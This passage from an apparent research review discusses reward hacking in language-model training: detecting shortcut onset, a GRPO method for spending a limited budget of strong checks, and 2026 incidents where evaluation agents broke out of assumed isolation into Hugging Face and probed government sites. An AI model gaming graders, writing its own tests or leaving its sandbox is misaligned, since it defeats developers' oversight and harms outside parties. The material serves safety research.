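The odds ratio is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one, measured over the first 60 steps. When the ratio is high, training that favours good answers also favours the feature. In both tasks, hacking began earlier for features with higher ratios. The pattern is tentative because there were only six runs, but an auditor who suspects several biases could use a short trial run to estimate which one an agent will exploit first.

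A short trial would not have revealed the hacking itself, because none of the six runs showed any in the first 60 steps. The two runs without hacking also had a biased judge, so a clean training run doesn't prove that the grader is sound.

The detector is a language-model agent that reads the tasks, answers, rubrics and total scores in the training logs, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the shortcut is, measures how often it occurs and estimates when it began. These estimates were off by 20 steps on average. The largest error was 82 steps, for the layout bias, where the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the threshold. Two simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

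Each of these runs had only one planted bias, but real judges have several at once. All six runs in the comparison contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm. The detector also needs later answers to compare with earlier ones, so it is better at identifying when a shortcut began than at preventing it.

### Spending a limited budget of strong checks

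Another approach is to re-check some answers during training with a more reliable grader. If that grader is too expensive to run on every answer, the developer has to decide which ones to check and what reward to give detected hacks. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* derives both choices from how GRPO, a common training method, uses rewards. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same task and reinforces each according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average.

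Suppose a group has 16 programs, each earning 3.5 if it passes the weak grader and 0.5 if it fails. Four programs pass by cheating and the rest fail, so the average is 1.25 and each hack is 2.25 above it. If the strong check catches all four and their reward drops to 0.5, every program has the same reward and the group has no effect on training. In the paper, a caught hack instead earns 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5. The average becomes −0.25 and each hack is now 2.25 below it, so training discourages cheating as strongly as it would have encouraged it without the strong check.

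The same arithmetic shows which answers to check. A hack is about 2.8 above the average when it is the only pass in its group, but only about 0.2 above when it is among 15 passes. The method therefore checks whole groups, starting with those with the fewest passes, until it has checked a preset share of all passes.

The paper tested this on programming problems where an agent could cheat by supplying its own test function. About a quarter of answers were hacks at the start, and training continued for 40 steps. The table gives the share of answers that were hacks in the last ten steps.

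| Groups checked | Passes checked | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | not applicable | 53% |
| Random order | 33% | −2.5 | 36–52% |
| Fewest passes first | 33% | −2.5 | near 0% |
| Fewest passes first | 20% | −2.5 | 0.1–0.3% |
| Fewest passes first | 10% | −2.5 | 40–45% |
| Eight groups with fewest passes | varies | 0.5 | 46% |
| Eight groups with fewest passes | varies | −2.5 | 0.04% |

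Checking the right groups was not enough without the larger penalty. In three runs on the programming problems, the researchers checked every pass but gave hacks the same reward as failures, and 21, 1 and 8 per cent of answers were still hacks at the end. Xiaomi's run also treated hacks as ordinary failures, by setting their reward to zero. If every pass in a group is a confirmed hack, all the rewards become zero and the group does nothing to discourage hacking. Xiaomi's models and tasks were very different, so the figures from the programming runs can't be used to estimate its hacking rate.

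On a second set of tasks, arithmetic puzzles, the method used 28 per cent as many strong checks as a full audit, and its accuracy on new problems was within about two points of the full audit's.

The paper also describes a forecast that a developer can make before continuing a run. The researchers took about 1,000 tasks, computed how far hacks would score above or below their group averages after the planned checks, and used the sign to predict whether hacking would disappear. The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance. The forecast requires a starting model that already hacks, so it can't replace an audit before training.

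Forty steps may also be too few to establish that hacking is gone. In one run with a 10 per cent budget and a much heavier penalty, hacking fell to 2 per cent, rose to 10 per cent by the end, and reached 45 per cent within ten steps of training resuming. The experiments used small models, and the paper assumes that the strong check is reliable. If it has blind spots, training would push the agent towards them.

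### Routes outside the assumed boundary

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the incident in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. The same month, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, which concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so an audit that considered only actions possible under isolation would have missed their route, just as an upper bound misses plans that use actions left out of the model.

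In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That condition resembles a requirement for a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument would need evidence about the grader and evidence that the isolation works. In the Avalon-M1 run, the sandbox that should have stopped the supposed Rust server from running Python never started, and the grader ran the server without it and gave no warning.
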